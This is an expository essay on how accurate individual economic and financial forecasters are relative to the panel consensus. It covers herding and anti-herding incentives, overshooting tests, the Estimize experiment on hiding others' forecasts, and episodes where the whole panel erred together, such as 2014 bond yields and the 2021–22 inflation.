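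Rich and Tracy studied the European Central Bank's panel, comparing each member's errors with the panel's average error in the same round. Some members were relatively accurate when forecasting was easy, and others when it was hard. Members tended to show the same pattern for inflation, growth and unemployment, so it is less likely to be due to chance. Most of the ranking changed between calm and volatile periods. Forecasters' rankings from a quiet decade may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy in a crisis.

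In Clements's US data, forecasters who were more accurate in the first half of the period tended to be more accurate in the second. The rank correlation was about 0.5 for current-quarter forecasts and between 0.26 and 0.5 for year-ahead forecasts, depending on how he combined the three variables. The year-ahead persistence disappeared after he corrected the forecasts for inefficient use of information. The same forecasters seem to have kept doing well mainly because others kept making avoidable mistakes.

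A forecaster can be better than other forecasters without being better than their average. In *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020) looked for people who could beat the average in a monthly Bloomberg survey covering 14 American economic variables. With hundreds of forecasters, some of their tests involved more than a thousand comparisons. Even if everyone were only as good as the average, a test with a 5% false positive rate would identify about 50 winners in a thousand comparisons. Some forecasters seemed to beat the average when tested individually, but once Qu and colleagues allowed for the number of comparisons, they found almost no evidence that anyone did, either on a particular variable or across all of them. Many of the same forecasters clearly beat a simple statistical model, so they had some skill. Tests this strict can also miss small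 advantages, so the results do not show that everyone was equally good.

A reader could also use past records to give better forecasters more weight, without picking a single winner. In *Combining expert forecasts* (2013), Genre, Kenny and colleagues tried several methods on the European Central Bank's panel, including weighting members by past accuracy, estimating the best weights statistically and dropping extreme forecasts. When they tested the methods on later periods, only a few beat the simple average for growth and unemployment. One reason, according to Clements, Rich and Tracy, is that members miss so many rounds that there is often too little shared history to estimate the weights.

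Averaging just five to ten forecasters also provides nearly all the benefit of averaging a larger group. Diebold and colleagues found this in a February 2026 version of their paper by drawing random groups of different sizes from the American panel for 1968 to 2023. This means that most of the remaining error is shared among forecasters, so adding more of them does little to reduce it.

### From one question to a long record

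Shared error also explains why many people beat the average on a single question but few do so over a long record. Diebold and colleagues found that averaging reduces the mean squared error of growth forecasts to about 80% of a typical individual's and that of inflation forecasts to about 60%. If all forecasters are equally accurate and every pair's errors are equally correlated, these figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 for growth and 0.6 for inflation.

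When errors are this similar, most of the panel usually misses in the same direction. If growth turns out far below the consensus, almost everyone who was gloomier than the average beats it, whatever their reasons. If growth next turns out far above the consensus, the optimists beat it instead. Each time, a large minority is closer than the average and the rest are further away, but the minority is not necessarily made up of the same people.

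A panel member is less likely to beat the average by luck as the number of questions grows. The table gives the chance that a particular member has a lower mean squared error than the average after a given number of questions. It assumes a large panel of equally good members, normally distributed errors, and independent questions.

| Number of questions | Growth (correlation 0.8) | Inflation (correlation 0.6) |
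|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 38% |
| 10 | 22% | 11% |
| 20 | 14% | 4% |
| 40 | 6% | 1% |

A forecaster with no special ability beats the average about four times in ten, but has little chance of being ahead of it after ten years of quarterly forecasts. The Blue Chip figures fit this pattern. Their scores combine several variables, which removes some of the luck, so 31% of individual forecasts beat the consensus instead of about 40%. Over 15 years, no forecaster finished ahead of the consensus.

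More of Zarnowitz's forecasters beat the average than the table predicts. They had answered 23 surveys on average, and with that many independent questions, only about 12% should have beaten the average on growth and 3% on inflation. The actual shares were 22% and 26%. Part of the gap may be skill, since some forecasters were more accurate than others. But the questions were also not independent. Someone who expects higher inflation than the rest of the panel usually keeps expecting it for several quarters. In the 1970s, when the panel kept underestimating inflation, such a person could beat the average in many consecutive surveys by holding the same opinion.

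To keep beating the panel average over the long run, a forecaster would need a typical error about 11% smaller than an ordinary member's on growth and about 23% smaller on inflation. An economist can therefore be clearly better than most colleagues and still do worse than their average, particularly on inflation, where averaging removes more of the error.

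## Why experts state forecasts nearer to or further from the consensus

A published forecast isn't always the forecaster's best estimate. An economist who privately expects growth of 3% when colleagues are forecasting 2% may publish 2.5% to stay near them, which is herding, or 4% to stand out, which is anti-herding. Someone who moves towards the consensus because other forecasters probably know something is not herding, as long as they give that evidence no more weight than it deserves.

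### Safety in numbers, and the prize for standing out

Forecasters may herd because employers and clients can't see how good their information is, and so judge them by results. Suppose the consensus forecast for growth is 2% and one economist's own work points to 3%. If she publishes 2% and growth is 3.5%, everyone has missed, and her employer will probably blame an unforeseeable shock. If she publishes 3% and growth is 1.5%, the others were closer, and her employer may conclude that she is bad at her job. If being wrong alone would hurt her more than being right alone would help her, she has a reason to shade her forecast towards 2%.

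Weak forecasters may have the strongest reason to state forecasts nearer to the consensus, because doing so makes them look like better forecasters. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2008) attributes this argument to Trueman. It also describes evidence from Hong and colleagues that less experienced stock analysts herd more and face harsher consequences for forecasts that are both bold and poor. However, *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) argues that clients who understand the incentive to shade forecasts will allow for it, so in equilibrium the forecasts become less precise instead of leaning towards the consensus.

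Contests create the opposite incentive, to forecast away from the consensus. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum assume that forecasters earn money for accuracy and for publicity, which is shared by those who come closest. Suppose 20 forecasters agree that growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance each of being 1% or 3%, and a 5% chance each of being 0% or 4%. All 20 would forecast 2% if they were paid only for accuracy, but if they were paid only for publicity, ten would forecast 2%, four 1%, four 3%, one 0% and one 4%. Someone who forecasts 2% has a 50% chance of winning but would share the prize with nine others, while the person who forecasts 4% has a 5% chance of winning the whole prize. Every forecaster can expect 5% of the prize on average, so nobody gains by switching.

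The forecaster at 4% looks like a bold dissenter but has the same information and opinions as everyone else. The 4% forecast has an information weight of zero and a mean squared error of 4.8, against 0.8 for a forecast of 2%. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) similarly conclude in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that people who want to beat their rivals have a reason to state more extreme probabilities than they believe.

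Real forecasters compete for publicity. Laster and colleagues note that the publisher of Blue Chip Economic Indicators holds an annual dinner for the year's most accurate forecaster, and that reporters have little reason to embarrass the least accurate one. They sorted 20 years of Blue Chip growth forecasts by type of employer. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, strayed furthest from the consensus, while those at banks and industrial companies stayed closest. Independents may also use more unusual methods, so the pattern is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it. Straying didn't make forecasters more accurate, since the consensus beat virtually all of them.

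Theory alone doesn't establish which incentive is stronger, even for a single group such as newcomers. In a model by Prendergast and Stole, as summarised by Naujoks and colleagues, newcomers exaggerate to appear talented and grow cautious once they have a reputation to lose. Hong and colleagues' evidence instead suggests that inexperienced analysts stay closer to the consensus.

### What each incentive does to the information in a dissent

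Suppose the consensus forecast for a company's earnings is $1.00 a share, and an analyst's private evidence points to $1.40. That evidence is noisy, so it deserves a weight of only 25%, which makes her best estimate $1.10. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, call the weight that the private evidence deserves h, and the weight that the analyst actually gives it k. Then

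published forecast = consensus + k × (private evidence − consensus)

expected outcome = consensus + h × (private evidence − consensus)

The information weight of the analyst's dissent, β, is therefore h/k. The table shows how β changes when her behaviour varies but her information stays the same.

| Behaviour | Weight she uses (k) | Published forecast | Information weight (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | 12.5% | $1.05 | 2 |
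| Honest | 25% | $1.10 | 1 |
| Anti-herding | 50% | $1.20 | 0.5 |
| Ignoring the consensus | 100% | $1.40 | 0.25 |

Herding makes dissents smaller but more informative for their size, so a reader who knew that an analyst was herding should move further from the consensus than she did. Anti-herding makes dissents larger and less informative for their size, and the reader should then move only part of the way toward the analyst's forecast. But readers rarely know whether an analyst is herding or anti-herding. A forecast 20 cents from the consensus could come from a cautious analyst with unusually strong evidence or from one with ordinary evidence who exaggerates her disagreement.

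The consensus in this example is the one the analyst could see before she published. An honest analyst has already taken it into account, so β is 1, and by the midpoint rule her forecast should beat the consensus more often than not.

### Testing for overshooting

Researchers can't see private evidence either, but they can check whether the outcome falls above or below a forecast. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) built a test on this in *Who herds?*, and Naujoks and colleagues set out its steps. An honest forecast should be as likely to be too high as too low, whether it is above or below the consensus. The test measures how often forecasts above the consensus turn out too high and how often those below it turn out too low, then averages the two rates. The average is 50% if forecasters are honest and higher if they anti-herd. It is lower if they herd, because their forecasts stop short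 of their best estimates, so outcomes tend to lie further from the consensus than the forecasts do.

Averaging the two rates removes the effect of shocks and general optimism. In Germany, 83% of the earnings forecasts for 1998 were too high. Of the forecasts above the consensus, 86% were too high, while only 18.5% of those below it were too low. The first rate alone would suggest wild exaggeration, but the average was 52.3%, close to what honest forecasts would produce. Unlike a simple measure of how closely forecasts cluster, the test also doesn't count forecasts as herding just because they are based on similar information.

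Bernhardt and colleagues found that American analysts anti-herd, meaning that their forecasts overshoot in the direction of their private information. An analyst with good news is right to forecast above the consensus, but goes too far above it. Naujoks and colleagues applied the same test to 77,279 forecasts of German companies' annual earnings from 1994 to 2005. Forecasts above the consensus were too high 61.7% of the time, and those below it were too low 54.9% of the time, for an average of 58.3%. This average was above 50% in every year. It was 61% for the companies with the most analysts and 56% for those with the fewest. That difference would make sense if analysts find it harder to get noticed in a crowd, but the American study found the opposite relation.

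An analyst can overshoot and still beat the consensus. If the consensus is $1.00, the analyst forecasts $1.10 and earnings are $1.08, the analyst's forecast is too high but much closer than the consensus. In the model behind the earlier table of win rates, if 58.3% of dissents at a distance of 1σ overshoot, β is about 0.8 and the win rate is about 61%. The German analysts' dissents could therefore still have been useful, even though they were exaggerated.

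Chen and Jiang measured the size of the exaggeration as well as its frequency. Using 1,367,599 forecasts by 5,306 analysts between 1985 and 2001, they regressed each forecast's error on its distance from the consensus of earlier forecasts. In their model, honest forecasts would give a slope of zero. The slope for the whole sample was 0.19, which suggests mild exaggeration, but it became −0.17 when they divided everything by the share price, which suggests the opposite, so the overall average is not very informative.

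The difference between good news and bad news was much clearer. The slope was 0.75 for forecasts above the consensus (a β of about 0.25) and −0.14 for those below it (a β of about 1.14). These figures exclude a general optimism of about 13 cents a share, which was nearly the same on both sides. Dividing by the share price made the difference larger. If two analysts are equally far from the consensus, one above and one below, the lower forecast therefore deserves much more weight.

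One reason may be that analysts want to please the companies they cover. Chen and Jiang quote a research official at the bank CSFB who wrote, "I will NOT lower numbers on AOL, even though they can't make them". Analysts whose employers later handled a company's share or bond issues exaggerated good news about it more than others did, although their optimism may have helped to win the business. Misweighting was also worst when the earnings announcement was far off. About 80% of forecasts above the consensus were too high two years before the announcement, compared with about 50% a month before.

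Whether analysts exaggerate on purpose is harder to establish. Chen and Jiang found that among analysts with similar past records, the less able ones exaggerated more, and took this as a sign that these analysts were gambling on a lucky success. They argue that overconfident analysts would not know their own ability, so ability should not affect how much they exaggerate once their record is taken into account. But poor forecasters may overrate themselves more than good ones. The overshooting test also cannot distinguish overconfidence from deliberate exaggeration, because both lead analysts to overshoot in the same way.

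Currency forecasters are a useful comparison because they seem to have little private information to exaggerate. Allayioti and Garratt's *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a recent European Central Bank working paper, studied forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar up to 2024, with 40 to 50 forecasters for most of them. In tests of whether forecasters revised towards the current consensus, 86% suggested herding. Only 44% did when the tests used the previous consensus, which forecasters could actually have seen. The second figure is fairer, because forecasters who respond to the same news at the same time will appear to follow one another. Tests based on forecast errors found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases, and mostly anti-herding in the rest.

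Allayioti and Garratt also checked whether forecasters revise their own forecasts too far. A forecaster over-revises if, for example, she raises her forecast by 10 cents when the news justifies 6. They found significant evidence of misjudged revisions for only one of the nine currencies at a one-month horizon, but for all nine at six months, and most of it pointed to over-revision. A forecaster who over-revises will often overshoot the consensus too, even if she ignores other people's forecasts. At horizons of up to six months, at least 95% of individual forecasters would have had smaller errors if they had assumed that the exchange rate would not change. Allayioti and Garratt conclude that disagreement in this market mostly reflects different views, noise and individual error. A dissenting currency forecast therefore deserves little weight, whatever the forecaster's motive.

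Some evidence does support herding. *Do Analysts Herd?* (Jegadeesh and Kim, 2007) found herding in analysts' recommendations to buy or sell shares. Share prices moved more when a new recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved towards it. Recommendations may differ from earnings forecasts because they have no announcement day with a clear winner. But a later study, *Do Financial Analysts Herd?*, used mergers between brokerages to examine earnings forecasts and found an incentive to herd in those too. The evidence for anti-herding in earnings forecasts is stronger, but studies disagree.

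### Bold analysts and habitual dissenters

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, studied American analysts from 1989 to 1998 and found that bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than the others. They called a forecast bold if it was above both the consensus and the analyst's own last forecast, or below both. For example, if an analyst's last forecast was $1.00 and the consensus is now $1.06, a new forecast of $1.08 or $0.97 is bold, while one from $1.00 to $1.06 counts as herding. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a large brokerage, and less likely to be bold if they covered many industries.

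This seems to contradict Clements's finding that economists who habitually stand far from the panel are less accurate. The two studies measure different things, which explains part of the discrepancy. A forecast one cent above both numbers is bold by Clement and Tse's definition, but it is hardly contrarian if the other forecasts are spread over 20 cents. They also compared bold forecasts with herding forecasts, and a bold forecast could be more accurate than a herding one but less accurate than the average of all forecasts.

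New information probably explains much of the advantage. An analyst who has just learned something important has a reason to move away from both the consensus and her own previous forecast, while one who has learned nothing has little reason to do more than drift towards the others. Clement and Tse's third result supports this. Herding revisions were more closely related to the errors that remained afterwards, so analysts who revised cautiously tended to have moved too little, judging by the actual earnings. *Individual-Analyst Characteristics and Forecast Error* similarly finds that analysts who usually stayed near the consensus were more likely to repeat their errors from one period to the next. This is compatible with the evidence of overshooting. If the best estimate is $1.10, an analyst who exaggerates and says $1.14 is still closer to it than one who herds and says $1.03.

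Timing is a less convincing explanation of why bold forecasts beat timid ones. Later forecasts are usually more accurate, but according to Naujoks and colleagues, Clement and Tse found that forecasts made further ahead of the announcement were more often bold. Bold forecasts therefore seem to have been more accurate despite their timing.

Timing matters much more when we compare an analyst with the consensus. Analysts publish one after another, so each can use news that came out after the others' forecasts. In Chen and Jiang's data, the average analyst's forecasts fell on the same side of the earlier consensus as the actual result about 62% of the time and beat that consensus about 57% of the time, leaving out ties. Only about 26% of Zarnowitz's economists beat the average of their own panel. The analyst figures are shares of forecasts and the economist figure is a share of people, but the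 analysts were also compared with an out-of-date consensus.

One reason a panel's dissents look so much worse when we measure them against the average from the same round is that distances from an average always add up to zero. In the earlier example, four people forecast 1, 2, 3 and 6, their mean is 3, and the outcome is 5. The outcome is 2 above the mean, which is towards the person who said 6 but away from those who said 1 and 2. If we estimate a single information weight for all the members together, the positive and negative distances cancel and the weight is exactly zero, in every round and for every outcome. One member's dissents can have a positive weight only if other members' dissents have a negative one. An earlier consensus imposes no such limit, because if good news arrives and every analyst raises her forecast, they can all be above the old consensus and all be right.

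A stale consensus can therefore explain much of the gap between analysts and economists, but not why bold forecasts beat timid ones, because the timid analysts had the same outdated consensus to improve on. An analyst's forecast does have an advantage for a reader who sees it on the day it comes out, but that advantage disappears once the other analysts catch up.

The remaining difference is that Clement and Tse classified individual forecasts, so the same analyst could be bold in March and timid in June, whereas Clements ranked forecasters by their average distance from the consensus over many years. Forecasters can keep dissenting for reasons unrelated to new information. For example, *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?* shows that when an analyst's out-of-consensus forecast for a quarter proves wrong, she adjusts her full-year forecast less in the direction of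 the surprise than an analyst who was close to the consensus. Her next dissent is then partly a defence of the last one, so it deserves less weight than a fresh opinion.

Even so, distance from the consensus isn't a reliable sign of a bad forecaster. Among Chen and Jiang's analysts, those who were more often on the right side of the consensus tended to stray slightly further from it, with a correlation of 0.18. Someone may stand apart because she knows more or because she exaggerates more, and her record can distinguish the two if it shows how often the outcome moved in her direction and how far. A direct test of the effect of habit would compare the same person's first dissent on a subject with her later repetitions of it. Comparing analysts with economists is only a rough substitute.

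### What happens when forecasters see each other's forecasts

*Local versus foreign analysts forecast accuracy* (2021) cites several studies in which herding improved the quality of forecasts. Other forecasters have useful information too, so a person who moves towards their forecasts will often become more accurate, though the average forecast may become less accurate.

Suppose four people's private estimates are 7, 9, 12 and 13, the outcome is 10, and the last published consensus was 8. If they publish their private estimates, their average squared error is 5.75, but the errors nearly cancel, and the mean of 10.25 has a squared error of only 0.06. Suppose instead that each of them moves halfway to the old consensus and publishes 7.5, 8.5, 10 and 10.5. Their average squared error falls to 2.2, but the mean is now about 9.1, and its squared error rises to 0.77. The mean is less accurate because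 the old consensus was too low, and moving toward it added the same error to every forecast.

In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) tested whether this happens in practice on Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast companies' earnings. About a third of the users they studied were financial professionals, and many of the rest were students or worked in technology. The site recorded which pages people opened, so Da and Huang could tell whether a user had looked at other forecasts for a company before making their own. They used 38,115 forecasts for 2,147 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015.

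Users who had looked at other users' forecasts put less weight on their own information and made smaller errors, by about 0.7 cents a share in the simplest comparison. But when Da and Huang averaged each group's forecasts for each announcement, the average from users who had not looked was closer to the outcome 59% of the time. Those users' forecasts were individually a little less accurate but more varied, and averaging cancelled enough of their errors to more than make up for the difference.

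People who look at others' forecasts may do so because they have no information of their own, so Da and Huang persuaded Estimize to run an experiment in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users, who could still see the Wall Street consensus. Da and Huang matched each of these blind forecasts with an ordinary user's forecast from about the same time, and kept the 103 announcements with at least 15 such pairs. The ordinary forecasts were individually more accurate by about a fifth of a cent, but the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the outcome than the average of the ordinary ones in 62 of the 103 cases. If the two averages were equally good and the cases independent, a result at least that favourable to the blind average would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

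In a pilot with 13 companies, users who forecast without seeing the other forecasts could look at them immediately afterwards and revise their own. Individual errors fell after revision for ten of the 13 companies. But the average of the original, blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies and less accurate for two, with one tie. Most of these differences were tiny. For Ford, the blind average missed by 3.4 cents and the revised one by 3.9, while for Apple they differed by about a hundredth of a cent.

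Because of these results, Estimize began in November 2015 to hide other people's forecasts from all users until they had made their own. Over the following year, the average of its users' forecasts beat the Wall Street consensus 64% of the time, up from 57% for the same companies before the experiment. Other things may have changed over that period, but Da and Huang found that the improvement was not due to more people taking part. The improvement was smallest for companies with more than 30 forecasts.

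These findings make anti-herding look less harmful. Forecasters who exaggerate their own information make their own forecasts worse, but may improve the average by offsetting the caution of others. Da and Huang suggest that overconfident users helped Estimize's average in this way. In *Classifying Forecasts*, Drake, Moon and Warren sorted professional analysts' revisions into five types, including contrarian, herding and independent ones, and found that the consensus was more accurate when it contained a more diverse mixture. The contrarians in the mixture were not necessarily right. A reader who has all the forecasts can benefit from a dissenter's independence by averaging them, without deciding whether to believe the dissenter.

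Copying can also preserve early errors. On Estimize, an error in the early average was more likely to remain in the final one when more of the late forecasters had looked at the earlier forecasts. The users whose forecasts attracted the most attention were no more accurate than the rest, but when they went above or below the current average, the final average tended to move in the same direction.

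## When the whole panel is wrong in the same direction

Forecasters can make the same mistake without copying one another, because they read the same official statistics and use similar theories and software. A single surprise can therefore make all their forecasts wrong in the same direction. Averaging the forecasts doesn't remove a shared error, but a dissenter who avoids it can beat nearly everyone.

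### Common data and common models

Bond forecasters tend to stay close to forward rates, the future interest rates that today's bond prices imply. According to Bloomberg's *HSBC's Major Says Inflation Wrong-Footed Wall Street on Yields* (2022), forward markets at the time implied a yield of about 3% on 10-year US government bonds in a year, and the median forecaster expected about 3.15%. Because forecasters share this input, most of the panel will be far off when forward rates are.

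Forecasters can also share a model. *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?* (Ferderer and Freedman, 2016) describes how the forecasting firm Laurence H. Meyer & Associates openly shared a desktop version of its model by the early 1990s and encouraged others to start from the Blue Chip consensus. The firm then won the panel's accuracy award twice in three years, which gave others more reason to imitate it. Between 1977 and 2011, the variance of the panel's growth forecasts fell by more than 70%. Ferderer and Freedman call the evidence about the firm largely anecdotal, and a calmer economy could also have reduced disagreement.

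Most economic models also assume that growth, inflation and interest rates return to normal levels after a shock. This is usually a good assumption, but when a shock lasts, the forecasters who rely on it all err in the same direction.

### A consensus that moves too slowly

The consensus can also lag behind the news. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, tested for this by checking whether a change in the consensus predicts its remaining error:

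outcome − new consensus = a + b × (new consensus − previous consensus) + error

If the consensus used all available information, b would be zero, because nobody could predict its error from its last revision. A positive b means that after the consensus rises, the outcome tends to be higher than the revised forecast.

Suppose news justifies raising an inflation forecast from 2% to 4%, but half the panel hasn't yet updated. The consensus has risen by one point to 3% and has one point still to go, so b is 1. More generally, if a share λ of forecasters keep their old forecasts, b is λ/(1 − λ). b is also positive if everyone moves only part of the way because the news is hard to interpret. Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at about 1.2 for US inflation forecasts, as if a little over half the panel kept its old forecasts each quarter.

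This favors a dissenter who moves early in the direction of the news, but not one who moves too far. If the consensus rises from 2% to 2.5% and b is 1.2, the outcome will average 3.1%. By the midpoint rule, a forecast between 2.5% and 3.7% should beat the consensus more often than not. If the remaining error has a standard deviation of one point, a forecast of 3.1% beats the consensus about 62% of the time, and a forecast of 4% only about 44%.

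*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) cites work by Bordalo and colleagues showing that individual forecasters typically overreact to news even though the consensus underreacts. This can happen because forecasters notice different pieces of news. Suppose a piece of news justifies raising the forecast by one point, but only four forecasters in ten notice it, and each raises their forecast by 1.5 points. The consensus rises by 0.6 points and ends up 0.4 too low, while the four who moved are 0.5 too high. The four are right to forecast above the consensus, but the consensus is still slightly more accurate.

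The size of the news also matters. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) found that forecasters of companies' revenue underreacted to moderate news but overreacted to exceptionally bad news. The relation can also change over time. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* summarises its author's joint tests with the economist Roman Frydman on inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021, and concludes that the errors did not follow one stable pattern. A slope estimated from past decades is therefore only a rough guide to how far the panel still has to move.

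### The record on recessions

Recessions are the best-documented example of a slow consensus. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares average private forecasts with actual growth in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counts any year in which output fell as a recession, for a total of 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or about 12%.

| Date of the forecast | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False alarms | Share of recession forecasts that came true | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
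|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% | 0.4 points |

Between April and October of the year before, forecasters cut their growth forecasts for 134 of the 153 recessions, but usually by too little. In October of the recession year itself, the consensus still expected growth in 35 cases. An and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar results, including one by Loungani from 2001. Ferderer and Freedman describe work by Ahir and Loungani on 62 national recessions in 2008 and 2009, none of which the consensus had predicted by the end of the preceding year.

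These figures make the consensus look somewhat worse than it was. An average forecast of 2% growth is compatible with a substantial chance of recession. Since recessions happen in only about one year in eight, a sensible central forecast will rarely be below zero a year ahead. Any forecaster will also look too optimistic when a researcher selects years because they turned out badly.

In a fairer test using all the years, An and colleagues checked whether one revision predicted the next, which it shouldn't if forecasters respond fully to news. When the consensus growth forecast fell by one point between October and April, it fell by a further 0.35 points on average by the following October. Forecasters were also slow to recognise booms. Even in December of boom years, the consensus forecast was about 1.5 points too low. This makes fear of announcing bad news a less convincing explanation,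 since forecasters have no obvious reason to fear announcing good news.

Consulting a second institution's forecast would have helped little. In its April forecasts for the following year, the International Monetary Fund predicted six of the 153 recessions and gave 14 false alarms. Its errors had a correlation of more than 0.9 with those of the private consensus.

Someone who always forecast zero growth would have been closer than the consensus in every recession it missed. But they would have done worse in most other years, because growth normally ended up nearer to the consensus than to zero. A pessimist therefore needs some way to tell when the consensus is about to miss a recession.

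### The interest rates that were sure to rise in 2014

The yield on 10-year US government bonds rose by 1.26 percentage points in 2013, to 3.04%. The Federal Reserve was reducing its bond purchases, and nearly all economists expected yields to keep rising. In Bloomberg's monthly survey, the share of respondents expecting a rise was 97% in January 2014, 95% in February and 97% in March, according to Pragmatic Capitalism's *The Metamorphosis of the Bond Bears*. In April, all 67 economists in a survey expected a rise, according to RealClearMarkets' *100% of Economists Think Yields Will Rise w/in 6 Months* (2014). Instead, the yield fell to about 2.2% by the end of the year.

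The forecasts relied on the Fed's plans and on yields returning to normal. In Institutional Investor's *It's Up, Up and Away for Treasury Bond Yields in 2014* (2014), the strategist Guy LeBas forecast a yield of 3.45% at the end of the year. The article noted that the historical average real yield plus 2% inflation would imply a yield of 4.5%. Some investors thought the old normal no longer applied. Treasury & Risk's *The Great Bond Debate* (2014) reports that Bill Gross, then at the fund manager Pimco, argued that growth and interest rates would not return to their levels before the financial crisis. Low inflation and slow wage growth supported this view.

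Investors were also less unanimous than economists. In JPMorgan's weekly survey of its clients, more than 70% were neutral on government bonds at the start of 2014. Someone who expected yields to stay at 3.04% would therefore have been a contrarian among economists but not among investors, and would have come closer to the actual yield than LeBas did.

Steven Major of HSBC did better still. *This Guy Called Bonds in '14. You Listening This Time?* (2015) credits him with forecasting a fall to about 2.1% when others expected yields to approach 4%. But the article featured him after he had been right. He began 2017 forecasting a year-end yield of 1.6%, and it ended at 2.41%, according to Financial Advisor's *Bond Bull's 1% Treasuries Yield View Is Suddenly Looking Prescient*. In late 2021, according to Bloomberg's *HSBC Bond Bull Retreats for 2021 With Inflation in Driver's Seat* (2021), he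 and his team still expected a yield of 1% at the end of 2022, when it was in fact nearly 3.9%. His belief that rates would stay low had been right for years, but it led him to a large error when inflation returned.

### Inflation in 2021 and 2022

In February 2021, the median forecaster in the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021) expected consumer prices to rise by 2.2% in both 2021 and 2022. Prices rose by about 7% in each year.

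Larry Summers was among those who warned of a large rise in inflation. In February 2021 he argued that the planned government stimulus was at least three times as large as the shortfall in output. His warning was less confident than people now tend to remember, since in March he put the chance of significantly higher inflation at about one in three. He still gave the outcome almost seven times the probability that someone who put the chance at 5% did. A dissenter on the panel needed only to get the direction right, because any forecast for 2021 between 2.2% and about 11% would have been closer than the median.

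During 2021, forecasters came to accept that inflation was high but kept expecting it to fall within a few quarters. In May, the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021) gave a median inflation forecast of 3.0% for 2021 but only 2.3% for 2022. NABE (2021), the association of American business economists, polled a separate panel of 49 forecasters that month, and they also expected inflation to moderate by the end of the year. In November, the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Project Slower Growth with Lower Unemployment* (2021) reported a median of 5.8% for 2021 and still only 2.7% for 2022.

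Forecasters kept this expectation into the following year. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters See Slower Growth in the First Quarter* (2022), published that February, shows a forecast of 5.5% inflation for the current quarter but only 2.7% by the third. Forecasters even slightly lowered their expectation for inflation over the next ten years. Some of the later error was bad luck, since they had answered the survey before Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy and food prices. But the forecast for 2022 had risen in five consecutive surveys before the invasion.

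### The recession that didn't come in 2023

The same economists were then too pessimistic. The National Association of Manufacturers reported in *Recession May Loom, Economists Say* (2022) that the Wall Street Journal panel's average probability of recession had risen from 49% in July 2022 to 63% in October. The 16 participants in the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2022) expected output to shrink at an annual rate of 1% in the second half of 2023. The first official estimate of growth for 2023 as a whole was 2.5%.

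This time, economists shared the assumption that the Federal Reserve couldn't bring down high inflation without causing a recession. The Spokesman-Review (2023) suggested that they agreed so closely because the Fed had deliberately caused a recession the last time it fought surging inflation. Hatzius argued that companies would cut vacancies rather than staff, which was a specific reason why the Fed might avoid a recession this time.

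Some doubters also treated the consensus itself as evidence against a recession. Yardeni QuickTakes' *The Most Widely Anticipated Recession Ever* (2022) cited "contrarian instincts" as a reason for greater confidence that the economy would merely slow down. This argument is weak on its own. In An and colleagues' data, the October consensus forecast a recession for the following year 32 times, and a recession followed in 14 of those cases (44%). Recessions occurred in only 12% of all country-years, so they were much more likely when the consensus forecast one. Still, someone who opposed every such forecast would have been right slightly more often than wrong.

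The panel still saw a risk of recession as 2023 passed without one. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023), forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk of a contraction in the current quarter but raised it for each of the next three. The economy kept growing in 2024.

### Warning signs and false alarms

All three episodes followed a break in trend. Yields had jumped in 2013, the pandemic and the stimulus had disrupted the economy by early 2021, and interest rates rose unusually fast in 2022. But a break doesn't show which way the panel is wrong. In 2014 forecasters expected the recent rise in yields to continue, while in 2021 they expected inflation to return to normal sooner than it did. In 2022 they overestimated the damage from higher rates.

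A break does justify a wider range of possible outcomes. New York Fed economist Marco Del Negro found that between 1982 and 2022, the Philadelphia Fed's panel was significantly overconfident when forecasting one to two years ahead and underconfident when forecasting less than a year ahead, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look*. Large surprises at the longer horizon are therefore more likely than the panel thinks, which helps dissenters on both sides. It also makes their wins less impressive, because even an uninformed dissenter wins more often when the consensus makes larger errors.

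Close agreement is a less reliable sign of shared error than the 2014 case suggests. Pragmatic Capitalism reports that a majority had expected rates to rise in all but a handful of surveys since the beginning of 2009. Agreement on a rise was therefore normal, and anyone who bet against it in 2013 lost badly. Before 2023, economists disagreed widely about the chance of recession, and the average was still misleading.

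Larger studies also disagree. Ferderer and Freedman found that at horizons of 18 to 24 months, the Blue Chip consensus made larger errors when its members agreed more. Reia and Fontanari found the opposite for growth forecasts on the Philadelphia Fed's panel. Both results are plausible, because forecasters may agree either when the future is easy to predict or when they all use the same model. Comparing the panel's current spread with its past errors is more informative. If forecasts for next year differ by half a point but the consensus usually misses by two points, the agreement is a poor guide to the forecast's accuracy.

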